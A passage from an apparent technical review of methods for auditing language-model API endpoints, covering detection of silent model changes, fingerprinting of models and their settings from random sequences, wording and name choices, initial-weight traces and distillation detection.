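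The controlled tests used TinyChange, a method of generating slightly altered models that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Chauvin and colleagues applied it to nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some of the altered versions for between 1 and 4,096 steps, each on a single ordinary chatbot conversation. In others, they removed some of the weights or added random noise to them. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each model and found that between 105 and 1,182 of them (about 0.5% to 6%) were border inputs. OLMo-2 began every answer with the same token, so they used its second token instead.

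Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a check on an altered model scores higher than a check on the original. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, the next-best method that uses only text, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

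Five border inputs with 10 answers each gave better results than one border input with 50 answers, probably because a change that leaves one tie intact may break another.

Log-probability tracking, the method from the 2025 paper, was slightly more accurate than B3IT. Some services return the log-probabilities of the top few tokens along with the text, so an auditor can see a small shift directly, without needing a tie. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached in 2025 returned log-probabilities.

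The 2025 paper also found that changes made with LoRA are hard to detect, even with log-probabilities. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small, low-rank correction to a model's weights. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did. None of the paper's three methods reliably detected LoRA. A provider's small LoRA update could therefore go unnoticed, although the updates that matter in practice probably involve many more steps.

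### Tests on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and tried up to about 2,000 single-token prompts on each endpoint. They reached the endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many companies' models, and left out the expensive ones.

They found at least one border input on 102 endpoints, or 78%, and at least five on 91, or 69%. Three of the 102 answered only after some reasoning, which makes each check more expensive. Two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service, both running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, did not expose their reasoning, which made the first token unavailable. Many recent models reason before they answer, so this limitation could rule out a lot of endpoints that auditors care about.

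The number of border inputs also depended on who hosted the model. Several companies' endpoints for DeepSeek V3.2 had dozens, but 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own endpoint revealed none. Chauvin and colleagues don't explain this case, but they report that many endpoints deviated from the theory at temperature 0, and they suspect that some services have special rules for that setting. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such rule, a workaround from December 2024 for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0.

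Providers could also remove the noise that makes ties visible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes model-serving software that gives the same result at any batch size but runs about 34% slower on average. On a service that used it, a border input would probably give the same answer every time at temperature 0. An auditor could still find ties at a slightly higher temperature, as long as the service draws tokens at random.

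Border inputs transfer poorly between models. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times as high as otherwise. Between endpoints serving different models, the odds were only 1.07 times as high, which is almost no relationship. An auditor therefore has to search each endpoint separately, but the search costs less than half a cent per endpoint on average.

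In a separate monitoring study that began earlier, Chauvin and colleagues started with a different list of 93 endpoints. They found border inputs on 53 of them and checked those endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more, which filtered out brief fluctuations. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

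Eight endpoints met this standard. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more involved other providers' endpoints for DeepSeek-V3-0324 around the time Together AI replaced that model, so those providers may have replaced it too. The other five have no public explanation.

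The field study is weaker evidence than the controlled tests. Nobody knew which of the 53 endpoints had changed, so there is no way to tell from the study how many changes B3IT missed or how many of its eight alarms were false. The one confirmed change was a complete replacement of the model, which much less sensitive methods could have detected. The evidence that B3IT can detect a single step of fine-tuning comes only from models that the researchers ran and altered themselves.

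### Possible causes of an alarm

An alarm is evidence that something about an endpoint has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. Fine-tuning, a new system prompt and different hardware can all move the logits enough to break a tie. The size of the shift doesn't help much either, because once a tie has collapsed, a tiny update and a large one produce the same distance from the reference. The winning token also doesn't indicate how the model is now disposed to behave.

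Ordinary engineering work can also cause a shift. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored endpoints with a different method and detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Anthropic reported that infrastructure bugs alone degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server in the worst hour.

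Asking the provider may not establish whether an endpoint has changed. Chauvin and colleagues contacted some of the providers whose endpoints had appeared to change during their 2025 study. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. One of those two added that it makes changes regularly.

B3IT also can't establish which model an endpoint is running. *KBF* (2026), a paper on a rival auditing method, points out that B3IT compares an endpoint only with its own earlier answers. If a provider had substituted a cheaper model before the auditor collected those reference answers, every later check would match.

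A provider could also send only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. If it diverted 10% of requests, an average of 1.5 of the 15 answers in a B3IT check would come from the substitute, which would barely move the score. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this that scores how surprising each response would be from the claimed model, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain very surprising. The adjustment is necessary because honest providers also use different temperatures and default system prompts. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the claimed model in at most 6.9% of audits. Unlike B3IT, it requires a copy of the claimed model's weights.

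After a real change, the old border inputs may no longer be ties, so the auditor may have to search for new ones. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but each of their checks takes 800 short requests instead of 15. Repeating the search costs very little. Earlier safety test results may also not apply to whatever the endpoint is now running, and repeating those tests is likely to cost more than the search.

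## Identifying a model and its settings from random sequences

A broken tie can show that an endpoint has changed, but not which model it now runs or with what settings. To find that out, an auditor needs an output that carries more information, such as a long random sequence, which is easy to collect. People can also be recognised from the random sequences they produce. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) studied random number sequences from 115 healthy volunteers. From 300 digits, they could tell whether two sequences came from the same person with an area under the ROC curve of 0.965. People's patterns stayed the same over a week.

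*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early, unsuccessful attempt to identify language models this way. The researchers collected 10,000 answers to a request for a random four-digit string. Three models always answered 1234, so that answer could not distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always answered 4529 under its default system prompt, but 8273 under a marketing prompt and 2341 under a Shakespeare prompt. Gubri and colleagues wanted to recognise a model under any system prompt, so they stopped relying on its natural answers. They used the target model's weights to search for a string of odd characters that, when added to the request, makes that model give a number chosen in advance. With four-digit numbers, this worked at least 95% of the time on the three models they targeted, while other models gave the chosen number at most 0.2% of the time. However, the method requires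 white-box access to the model the auditor is looking for.

FLIPS instead treats this problem as useful, because if the system prompt changes a model's random answers, those answers carry information about the prompt.

### How FLIPS turns a sequence into a fingerprint

The auditor picks two tokens, such as "City" and "load", and asks the model for 500 symbols drawn uniformly at random from the pair. The prompt includes a 30-symbol example and forbids any other text. Software then scans the answer for the two tokens and records one as 0 and the other as 1. If this yields fewer than 100 bits, the software repeats the request up to five times. After these retries, 2.2% of sequences still had fewer than 100 bits.

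Next, the software computes 57 statistics for each sequence. Thirty-two come from NIST's *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a set of tests that the US standards agency designed to check the generators used in cryptography. The other 25 mostly measure how each bit depends on the bits before it.

- The monobit test measures the balance between ones and zeros. One of NIST's examples has 42 ones and 58 zeros. The difference is 16, and dividing it by the square root of the sequence's length gives 1.6. A fair coin would produce a difference at least this large more than a tenth of the time, so the sequence passes.
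- The runs test counts unbroken blocks of identical bits. The sequence 1001101011 has seven runs: 1, 00, 11, 0, 1, 0 and 11. A hundred flips of a fair coin contain about 50 runs, while a model that alternates perfectly would write 100.
- The conditional frequencies record how often a 1 follows each possible combination of the previous one, two or three bits. For a fair coin, all 14 of these frequencies are close to 50%. If a model avoids writing the same symbol three times in a row, a 1 will follow 00 much more often than that.

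The last step uses XGBoost, a standard program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It learns from up to 300 labelled sequences per instance. To identify a target, the auditor collects 32 new sequences, and for each sequence XGBoost gives every known instance a probability. FLIPS then adds the logarithms of each instance's 32 probabilities, which lets weak evidence accumulate. If each sequence favours one instance over another by only 1.2 to 1, then 32 independent sequences favour it by about 340 to 1.

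The classifier works in two stages. The first predicts the model, and the second, trained only on that model's instances, predicts the settings.

### Which settings leave the clearest marks

Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 instances of 25 models, or 30 if abliterated versions count as separate models. The instances differed in temperature, system prompt and quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). FLIPS identified the right instance 60.1% of the time with eight sequences, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. A blind guess would be right 0.4% of the time.

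These are averages over 31 pairs of tokens. The best pair reached 81.7% and the worst 70.7%. Models often wrote more or fewer than 500 symbols, so some of the signal could have come from the length of the answers. But when Richardeau and colleagues kept only the first 100 bits of every sequence, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points.

FLIPS misidentified the model 1% as often as random guessing would, the temperature 5% as often, the quantization 19% as often and the system prompt 25% as often. The next table gives recall, the share of an instance's tests in which FLIPS named exactly that instance.

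| Setting | Recall |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 71.5% |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 86.6% |
| 8-bit weights, temperature 1.0, no system prompt | 60.7% |
| Abliterated (refusals removed) | 75.4% |
| Harmful system prompt | 86.2% |
| "Conservative" system prompt | 57.3% |
| "Liberal" system prompt | 55.0% |

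The 8-bit instances were harder to recognise than the 4-bit ones, probably because 8-bit storage changes the weights less, so the model behaves more like the original. Recall also varied between models, from 59.0% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to 91.6% for gemma-2-27b-it.

### Why the comparison with LLMmap is lopsided

The main competing method in these tests was LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), built for security testers who want to know which model an application uses. It sends eight queries, drawn from types such as "Who created you?", requests that most models refuse, and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network then identifies the model from the replies. Pasquini and colleagues looked for queries that different models answer differently but that each model answers in much the same way under any settings. Among 42 models, LLMmap was right 95.3% of the time when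 tested with system prompts that were not in its training data.

Richardeau and colleagues retrained LLMmap to recognise their 237 instances, and its accuracy never exceeded 33.4%. FLIPS reached 60.1% with the same number of queries (eight). However, LLMmap's designers had chosen its questions to hide the differences that this test measures, so the result doesn't show that random sequences reveal more about settings than ordinary text would.

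Ordinary text also reveals some information about a model's settings. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, analysed 288,000 responses to eight standard benchmarks and found that the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the outputs. But their fingerprint was easy to disturb. On one task with short answers, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the area under the ROC curve from 0.978 to 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

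### Why random sequences differ between instances

Richardeau and colleagues note that a language model's choice of each bit depends on the bits before it, which shouldn't be true of a random number generator. The fingerprint is probably strong because the preceding text usually makes one symbol much more likely than the other, so the sequence depends more on the model's own pattern than on random sampling. At a border input, the options are tied, so random sampling alone determines the output until a change to the model breaks the tie.

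The effect of temperature fits this account. If one symbol's logit is 2 higher than the other's, the model picks that symbol 88% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 99.3% of the time at temperature 0.4. The model therefore reproduces its pattern more consistently at the lower temperature, where FLIPS also did much better.

This is consistent with the theory of border inputs, in which a wide gap makes a change harder to see, because that theory concerns a very small change and a single token. A new system prompt can be a large change, and it may reverse which symbol is more likely at some points in the sequence. Each changed symbol then becomes part of the context for those after it, so the differences can multiply over hundreds of symbols. Richardeau and colleagues tested only larger differences, so FLIPS may well be much less sensitive than B3IT to a single step of fine-tuning.

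### Recognising a political prompt is not detecting political views

In the political rows of the table, the "conservative" prompt tells the model that it is speaking with a Conservative person and should answer in a way that stays true to that identity. The "liberal" prompt differs by one word. FLIPS had already learned from labelled sequences that each model wrote under each of these exact prompts, so these rows test only whether it could match new sequences to the right entry in its library.

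Inferring conservatism in an unknown model is a different task. A classifier would have to learn from some conservative models and then identify others it had never seen, with different weights and differently worded prompts. Richardeau and colleagues did not attempt this. Their classifier has 237 separate labels and no general category for "conservative". If an operator reworded the conservative prompt, the result would be a new instance, and the study gives no evidence that FLIPS would match it to the old conservative entry rather than, say, the liberal one.

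The political results are weak even as recognition. A classifier that got everything else right but guessed at random between the two political prompts would score 50%, and FLIPS scored 57% and 55%. Some of its errors may not have come from confusing these two prompts, so it may distinguish them better than the scores suggest, but the scores are little evidence of a strong political signal.

The harmful prompt was much easier to recognise, with a recall of 100% on two of the Qwen models. It tells the model to play an "evil trusted confidant" who is free of all ethics, and it also prescribes an odd format for the answers. It is several times longer than the political prompts. FLIPS might therefore be detecting the prompt's length and strangeness rather than its harmful intent. Testing a harmless prompt that was equally long and strange would help settle this.

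A regulator that has already found a certain model to be dangerous under a certain prompt could still use FLIPS to look for that combination elsewhere.

### Instances missing from the library

To test the open-set case, in which the target may be missing from the library, Richardeau and colleagues removed 23 of the 237 instances at random and repeated this five times. They added a detector that predicts whether the target is missing from measures of the classifier's uncertainty, such as the gap between its top two candidates. They trained the detector on simulated cases, in which they left out some of the known instances and treated them as unknown.

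FLIPS caught 41.1% of the tests on missing instances. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 22.9%, compared with 9.6% for flagging tests at random. In a batch of 1,000 tests with 96 on missing instances, FLIPS would flag about 172, about 39 of them correctly and 133 of them falsely.

Most of the difficulty comes from similar instances in the library. When FLIPS matched a missing instance to one in the library, the two differed in only one respect 90.9% of the time. For example, they might share a model and temperature but have different system prompts. When the researchers also removed these similar instances from the library, the detector's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.69 to 0.85. FLIPS is therefore much better at detecting an unfamiliar model than a familiar model with an unfamiliar prompt, which is the more important case for an auditor worried about hidden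 instructions.

### The error in the first version

The FLIPS abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, still gives much higher accuracies of 96% in the closed-set test and 90% in the open-set test. A data leak inflated both figures, and Richardeau and colleagues corrected it in November 2026.

The leak arose because some of the randomness tests don't apply to every sequence. Under NIST's rule, for instance, the runs test applies to a 500-bit sequence only if between about 41% and 59% of its bits are ones. When a test gave no result, the original code filled the gap with the average value for that instance, which it computed before separating the training data from the test data. Every gap in an instance's sequences therefore contained the same number, which identified the instance. Only 2–3% of the values were missing, but with most token pairs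 the majority of sequences had at least one missing value.

Without the leak, the original method's accuracy with eight sequences fell from 96.2% to 24.6%. Richardeau and colleagues then added statistics, collected more training sequences and introduced the two-stage classifier. These changes raised accuracy to 60.1%.

The leak had also produced a false finding. In the first version, instances that wrote less random sequences seemed easier to identify, because their sequences failed the tests' requirements more often and so had more gaps. In the corrected data, there is almost no relationship between how random an instance's sequences are and how easy it is to identify (rank correlation −0.06).

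### Identifying 51 models from one list of numbers

Meng and colleagues tried to identify only the model and not its settings, which is an easier task than the one in FLIPS. Their benchmark, NumPrint, contains 5,036 answers from 51 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt, in Chinese, Japanese or English, asks for 294 whole numbers from 1 to 355, each chosen "by first instinct", and forbids tools, sorting and regular patterns. One request yields hundreds of choices, while Bruckner builds his fingerprints from many separate one-word answers.

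The idea came from lm-detector, an open-source program that already identified models from lists of numbers. Meng and colleagues collected lists of a fixed length and compared many classifiers on them. Most of the classifiers used 944 statistics about each list, such as the frequency of each number and each final digit and the size of the jumps between neighbouring numbers. Their own design, SMCT, combines two neural networks, one that uses the 944 statistics and one that processes the numbers in order using attention, the mechanism on which language models are built. A small third component combines the two networks' predictions, weighting each by that network's confidence.

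| Classifier | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 944 statistics | 68.4% |
| Transformer | Numbers in order | 79.1% |
| XGBoost | 944 statistics | 82.8% |
| lm-detector | 429 statistics | 88.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 944 statistics | 91.3% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 944 statistics | 91.3% |
| SMCT | Both | 92.7% |

The full design, SMCT, classified 701 of the 756 test answers correctly, while linear discriminant analysis, a technique from the 1930s, classified 690 correctly, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. A gap of 11 answers on one random split of the data is too small to show that SMCT's added complexity is worthwhile. The fingerprint is strong enough for a simple classifier to detect if it is given good statistics.

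The length of the list affects accuracy more than the choice among the better classifiers does. Meng and colleagues cut the same answers short and retrained SMCT at each length. Accuracy was 50.3% with the first 32 numbers, 70.6% with 64, 83.6% with 128 and 91.4% with 256. Combining complete answers also raised accuracy, to 96.1% with two and 97.4% with five.

The remaining errors were mostly between closely related models, as they were with FLIPS. SMCT named the right developer 97.6% of the time from one answer and every time from four or five, but it still confused some models from the same company. It attributed six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 test answers to GPT-6.1 Sol, and eight of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 14 to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using five answers at a time made the Gemini confusion worse, and SMCT attributed 78% of the groups to the wrong model. When two models answer in nearly the same way, more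 answers can make the classifier repeat its mistake more consistently. The average of 92.7% over 51 models would therefore mislead a customer who suspected that a provider had replaced a model with a closely related one.

### What a random split leaves untested

Meng and colleagues randomly split each model's answers, using about 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test. The test answers therefore came from the same models as the training answers and were collected in the same way. The score measures how well SMCT recognises more data of the same kind, not how well it would work if a service added a system prompt or changed the temperature.

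This gap is serious because the researchers collected answers through several interfaces without separately controlling the system prompts, sampling settings, reasoning modes or earlier conversation. If most of one model's answers came through a particular interface, SMCT could have learned features of that interface along with those of the model.

FLIPS also relies on random splits of each instance's sequences. That suits its purpose better, because it is meant to recognise exact settings it has seen before. LLMmap passed a harder test of generalisation, since Pasquini and colleagues kept the training and test settings separate. They also tested a version that can add new models to its library without retraining. It was 91% accurate on models it had trained on and 81% accurate on models added later.

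A stricter test can lower a score much further than that. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examines a different fingerprint, based on how many tokens a service counts in a given prompt. The method worked perfectly during development. When it was tested on endpoints held back until the end, with thresholds fixed beforehand, it could make a usable comparison only half the time, and it then detected only half of the matches. These figures don't carry over to NumPrint, because lists of numbers are a different kind of evidence, but nobody has yet put NumPrint through a comparable test.

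NumPrint is also closed-set, so SMCT would attribute a list from a model outside its library to one of the 51 models in it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that wider use would require a way to detect unknown models. The FLIPS results suggest that new versions of models already in the library will be the hardest to recognize as unknown.

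## Formatting, wording and name choices as signs of a model's training

An auditor can also identify a model from its ordinary answers, because models differ in their wording, layout and choice of names. Researchers have used these differences to study where a model's habits come from.

### Recognising chatbots from ordinary answers

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. The classifier identified the right model from a single answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

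The classifier still works when the prompts change. Using four smaller open models, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to one collection of prompts and tested them on answers to another. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 99%.

Closely related models were harder to tell apart, as they were with random sequences. The classifier identified the right one of four Qwen2.5 sizes 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ordinary text gave little indication of temperature. When one model answered at five temperatures, the classifier identified the right temperature 37.9% of the time. FLIPS recognised temperature much more accurately, but it used 32 long random sequences instead of one answer.

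### Wording, layout and meaning

To find out which features the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The table gives results for the five chat models and for four base models. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the chat models and 25% for the base models.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat models | Base models |
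|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, with all words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

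A much simpler classifier, which only measured how often words and pairs of words appeared, still identified which chat model wrote an answer with 85.5% accuracy. It relied mostly on ordinary words and phrases. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer alone was enough for about 50% accuracy.

Formatting also identifies chat models fairly well, but it barely helps with base models, which mostly write plain text. Layout habits therefore seem to come largely from fine-tuning. However, models can still be identified when a user asks for a different layout. When Sun and colleagues asked the four smaller fine-tuned models for plain text without lists or bold type, identification accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Asking for one paragraph of at most 100 words reduced it to 93.0%.

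GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries. Sun and colleagues conclude from the high accuracy on rewritten text that models also differ in what they say. That is probably right, but a paraphrase can keep an answer's length and the order of its points as well as its meaning. The summaries keep less of all three, and accuracy on them was much lower. Differences in what an answer covers are also differences in content, because a user may care whether an explanation is thorough.

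These results also don't show that a classifier trained on original answers would work on paraphrased ones, since each classifier was trained on altered text. A company that secretly paraphrased another model's answers might still avoid detection by an auditor who had only the originals.

Sun and colleagues also asked a chatbot to compare pairs of answers, and it described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as concise. Such a difference in style is a disposition in a modest sense, but it isn't hidden, because anyone can see it by reading the answers.

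### Models trained on identical data

Differences in training data are the most obvious explanation for these fingerprints. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) first tested six public base models of similar size, trained on different data. Each model continued many web pages from their first 50 characters. A classifier then identified the right model 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Some of the distinguishing tokens probably came from how developers cleaned their data. For example, the Japanese model Sarashina2 often wrote "XXXX", which commonly replaces private phone numbers and email addresses.

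Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. They used two classifiers to identify which of three models wrote a text, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. One classifier used only the frequency of each token, and the other used the full text.

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy from token frequencies | Accuracy from full text |
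|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (initial weights and order of the data) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Model size had the largest effect on the full text, followed by the learning rate. The random seed had the largest effect on token frequencies, and most of that effect came from the order of the training data rather than the initial weights. Two models can therefore use tokens at different rates because they were trained on the same documents in a different order.

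These fingerprints are much fainter than those of models trained on different data, but an auditor could combine evidence from many texts. Suppose a classifier is right 46% of the time and its errors are independent and split evenly between the other two models. Its most common guess across 100 texts would be right about 97% of the time. The auditor would need a lot of labelled text from each candidate model. Suzuki and colleagues used up to a million samples per model.

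The differences also shrink with training. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, models with different data orders became harder to tell apart, as did models with different initial weights. But fine-tuning can introduce new differences. Three copies of one base model, fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders, could be told apart with 40.3% accuracy.

### Tracing a model to its initial weights

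Before training, a developer fills a network with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. This untrained network already favours some tokens. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models sequences of random tokens and recorded the top-scoring next token. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the same token came first for 6.35% of the inputs with one seed, and a different token came first for 10.2% with another. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely to come first, each would do so for 0.002% of inputs.

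Li and colleagues trace this to the network's design. Some of its layers apply a function that treats positive and negative values differently, which pushes the internal representations of all inputs in a shared direction. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, strengthen the effect. Tokens aligned with this direction get high scores, and the random weights determine which tokens those are. The effect varies with the architecture. In a small model based on Llama 2, no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of the inputs, and the most common top-ranked token changed with input length.

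Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, use these initial biases to test whether a suspect model descends from a known one:

1. Give both models the same sequences of random vectors, in place of the vectors that normally represent tokens.
2. For each model, find the outputs with the lowest average scores. Keep only those that are on both models' lists.
3. For each of these outputs, check whether the inputs that raise its score in one model also tend to raise it in the other.
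4. Compare these correlations with correlations between sets of random numbers. If they are significantly higher, with a p-value below 0.01, conclude that the models are related.

The test uses low-scoring outputs because training changes them less than high-scoring ones. The remaining signal is still tiny, with an average correlation of about 0.006 in one comparison between a model's initial and trained versions. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Tong and colleagues describe the biases as weak but statistically detectable.

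Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on the same data in the same order. The test matched each trained model only with its own initial version. It also identified a model after further training on children's stories or code, while four earlier methods missed the one trained on code.

On a benchmark of 58 public models, SeedPrints had an area under the ROC curve of 0.992. Two simpler methods that compare weights directly scored 0.994 and 0.995, so the main advantage of SeedPrints is in unusual cases, such as heavy retraining on a very different kind of text.

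To use SeedPrints, an auditor has to feed raw vectors into both models and read out their logits or final internal activations, which a commercial chat service doesn't allow. SeedPrints also traces weights rather than behavior, so it should find no relationship if a company trained its own network, with different initial weights, on another model's answers.

### Favourite names in stories

Names are among the easiest arbitrary choices to count. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. More than half contained a lighthouse. The table shows how often each word appeared per million words.

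| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

These counts include every mention, so a single story about Mara counts many times. Even so, a story about Mara is far more likely to come from GPT-5.4-Mini than from Gemini. The lighthouse is less informative because all four models used it often. Claude rarely used any of the three names, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

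Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted how many characters had each name instead of how often the name was mentioned. They had 20 models write stories in four languages, with five given items in each story. Some of the 20 were the same model in different modes. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. That name was Elias for Ministral 3 14B, Elara for Qwen 3.6 35B and Tiber for Gemma 3 27B.

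The popularity of names among parents doesn't explain these choices. In French, the models named 16.6% of characters Leo, a name given to 0.7% of babies. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most popular in the birth records.

*Antislop* (2025) found that the words and phrases a model overuses are similar within a model family and differ between families. In creative writing by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text. But unrelated models can overuse the same name. Elara was common in stories by OLMo, Qwen and Gemma, so an auditor who found it would still have several developers to consider. None of these three studies tested how accurately names alone can identify a model.

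The names a model chooses also depend on the prompt's language and format. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Elias in all four languages, but Gemma used Tiber mainly in English. Across the models, the 50 most common names in one language overlapped little with those in another. Showing the five items as a picture instead of a list made the names more varied in four of the five model families tested.

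Telling a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, the models settled on new favourites. Gemma switched to Hemlock and Ministral to Veyra. Llama 3.3 70B normally gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, but under the ban it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

A better method had the model propose several sets of names, then used a separate program to reject the ones the model had used too often. This cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. A company could use the same method to hide most of this fingerprint.

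### Where Elias and Elara came from

Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of these names because the Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data. Elias, Mara and Elara were rare in published novels and in the pretraining text. They were more common in the stories used for fine-tuning, but still much less common than in OLMo's stories. "Elara" appeared 108 times per million words in the fine-tuning stories and 6,626 times per million in OLMo's output.

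Of the 78,958 fine-tuning stories, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno identified as most typical of AI stories. The share rose from 3.0% in the first stage of fine-tuning, which uses example answers, to 8.0% in the second, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others. It was 10.9% in the final stage, reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favour stories with these words because many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters. They did not test this by removing the stories and retraining the model.

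They also think other developers probably used the same preference data. If so, several companies' models could have acquired the same names without any company copying another's model. The other three developers' training data isn't public, so this remains a conjecture.

### Inferring a student's teacher

Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's answers, a process called distillation. This is a cheap way to acquire a stronger model's abilities, but it may violate the terms of service of the teacher's provider.

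In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a teacher model from its student model's text. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, on answers from five larger open models. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following general instructions.

Wadhwa and colleagues found that grammar predicted a student model's teacher better than two more obvious methods did. The teacher's answers were not reliably the most similar to the student's, and the teacher did not reliably assign the highest probability to the student's text. For the grammar method, they replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old keeper climbed" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. They then used the 50 most common four-word patterns to predict the teacher.

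The method named the correct teacher model 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. It beat a classifier based on words and short phrases on six of the seven datasets and did slightly worse on the other. In every test, the true teacher was among the candidates the method chose from.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each answer from a possible teacher, they computed

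$$f=\ell_R-\ell_S,$$

where $\ell_S$ is the average negative log-probability per token that the student assigns to the answer, and $\ell_R$ is the same quantity for the earlier version. A score of 0.2 means that the student gives each token about 22% more probability, on average, than the earlier version did. The candidate with the highest scores is the likely teacher. Subtracting the earlier version's result matters because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict.

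This method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained for the test. It worked for only two of them when it used the student's probabilities without the earlier version. The method also correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

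It has three important limits:

- The auditor needs the probabilities that the student and its earlier version assign to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.
- The teacher's reasoning can be essential. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never identified it as the teacher. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so their models would be harder to identify as teachers.
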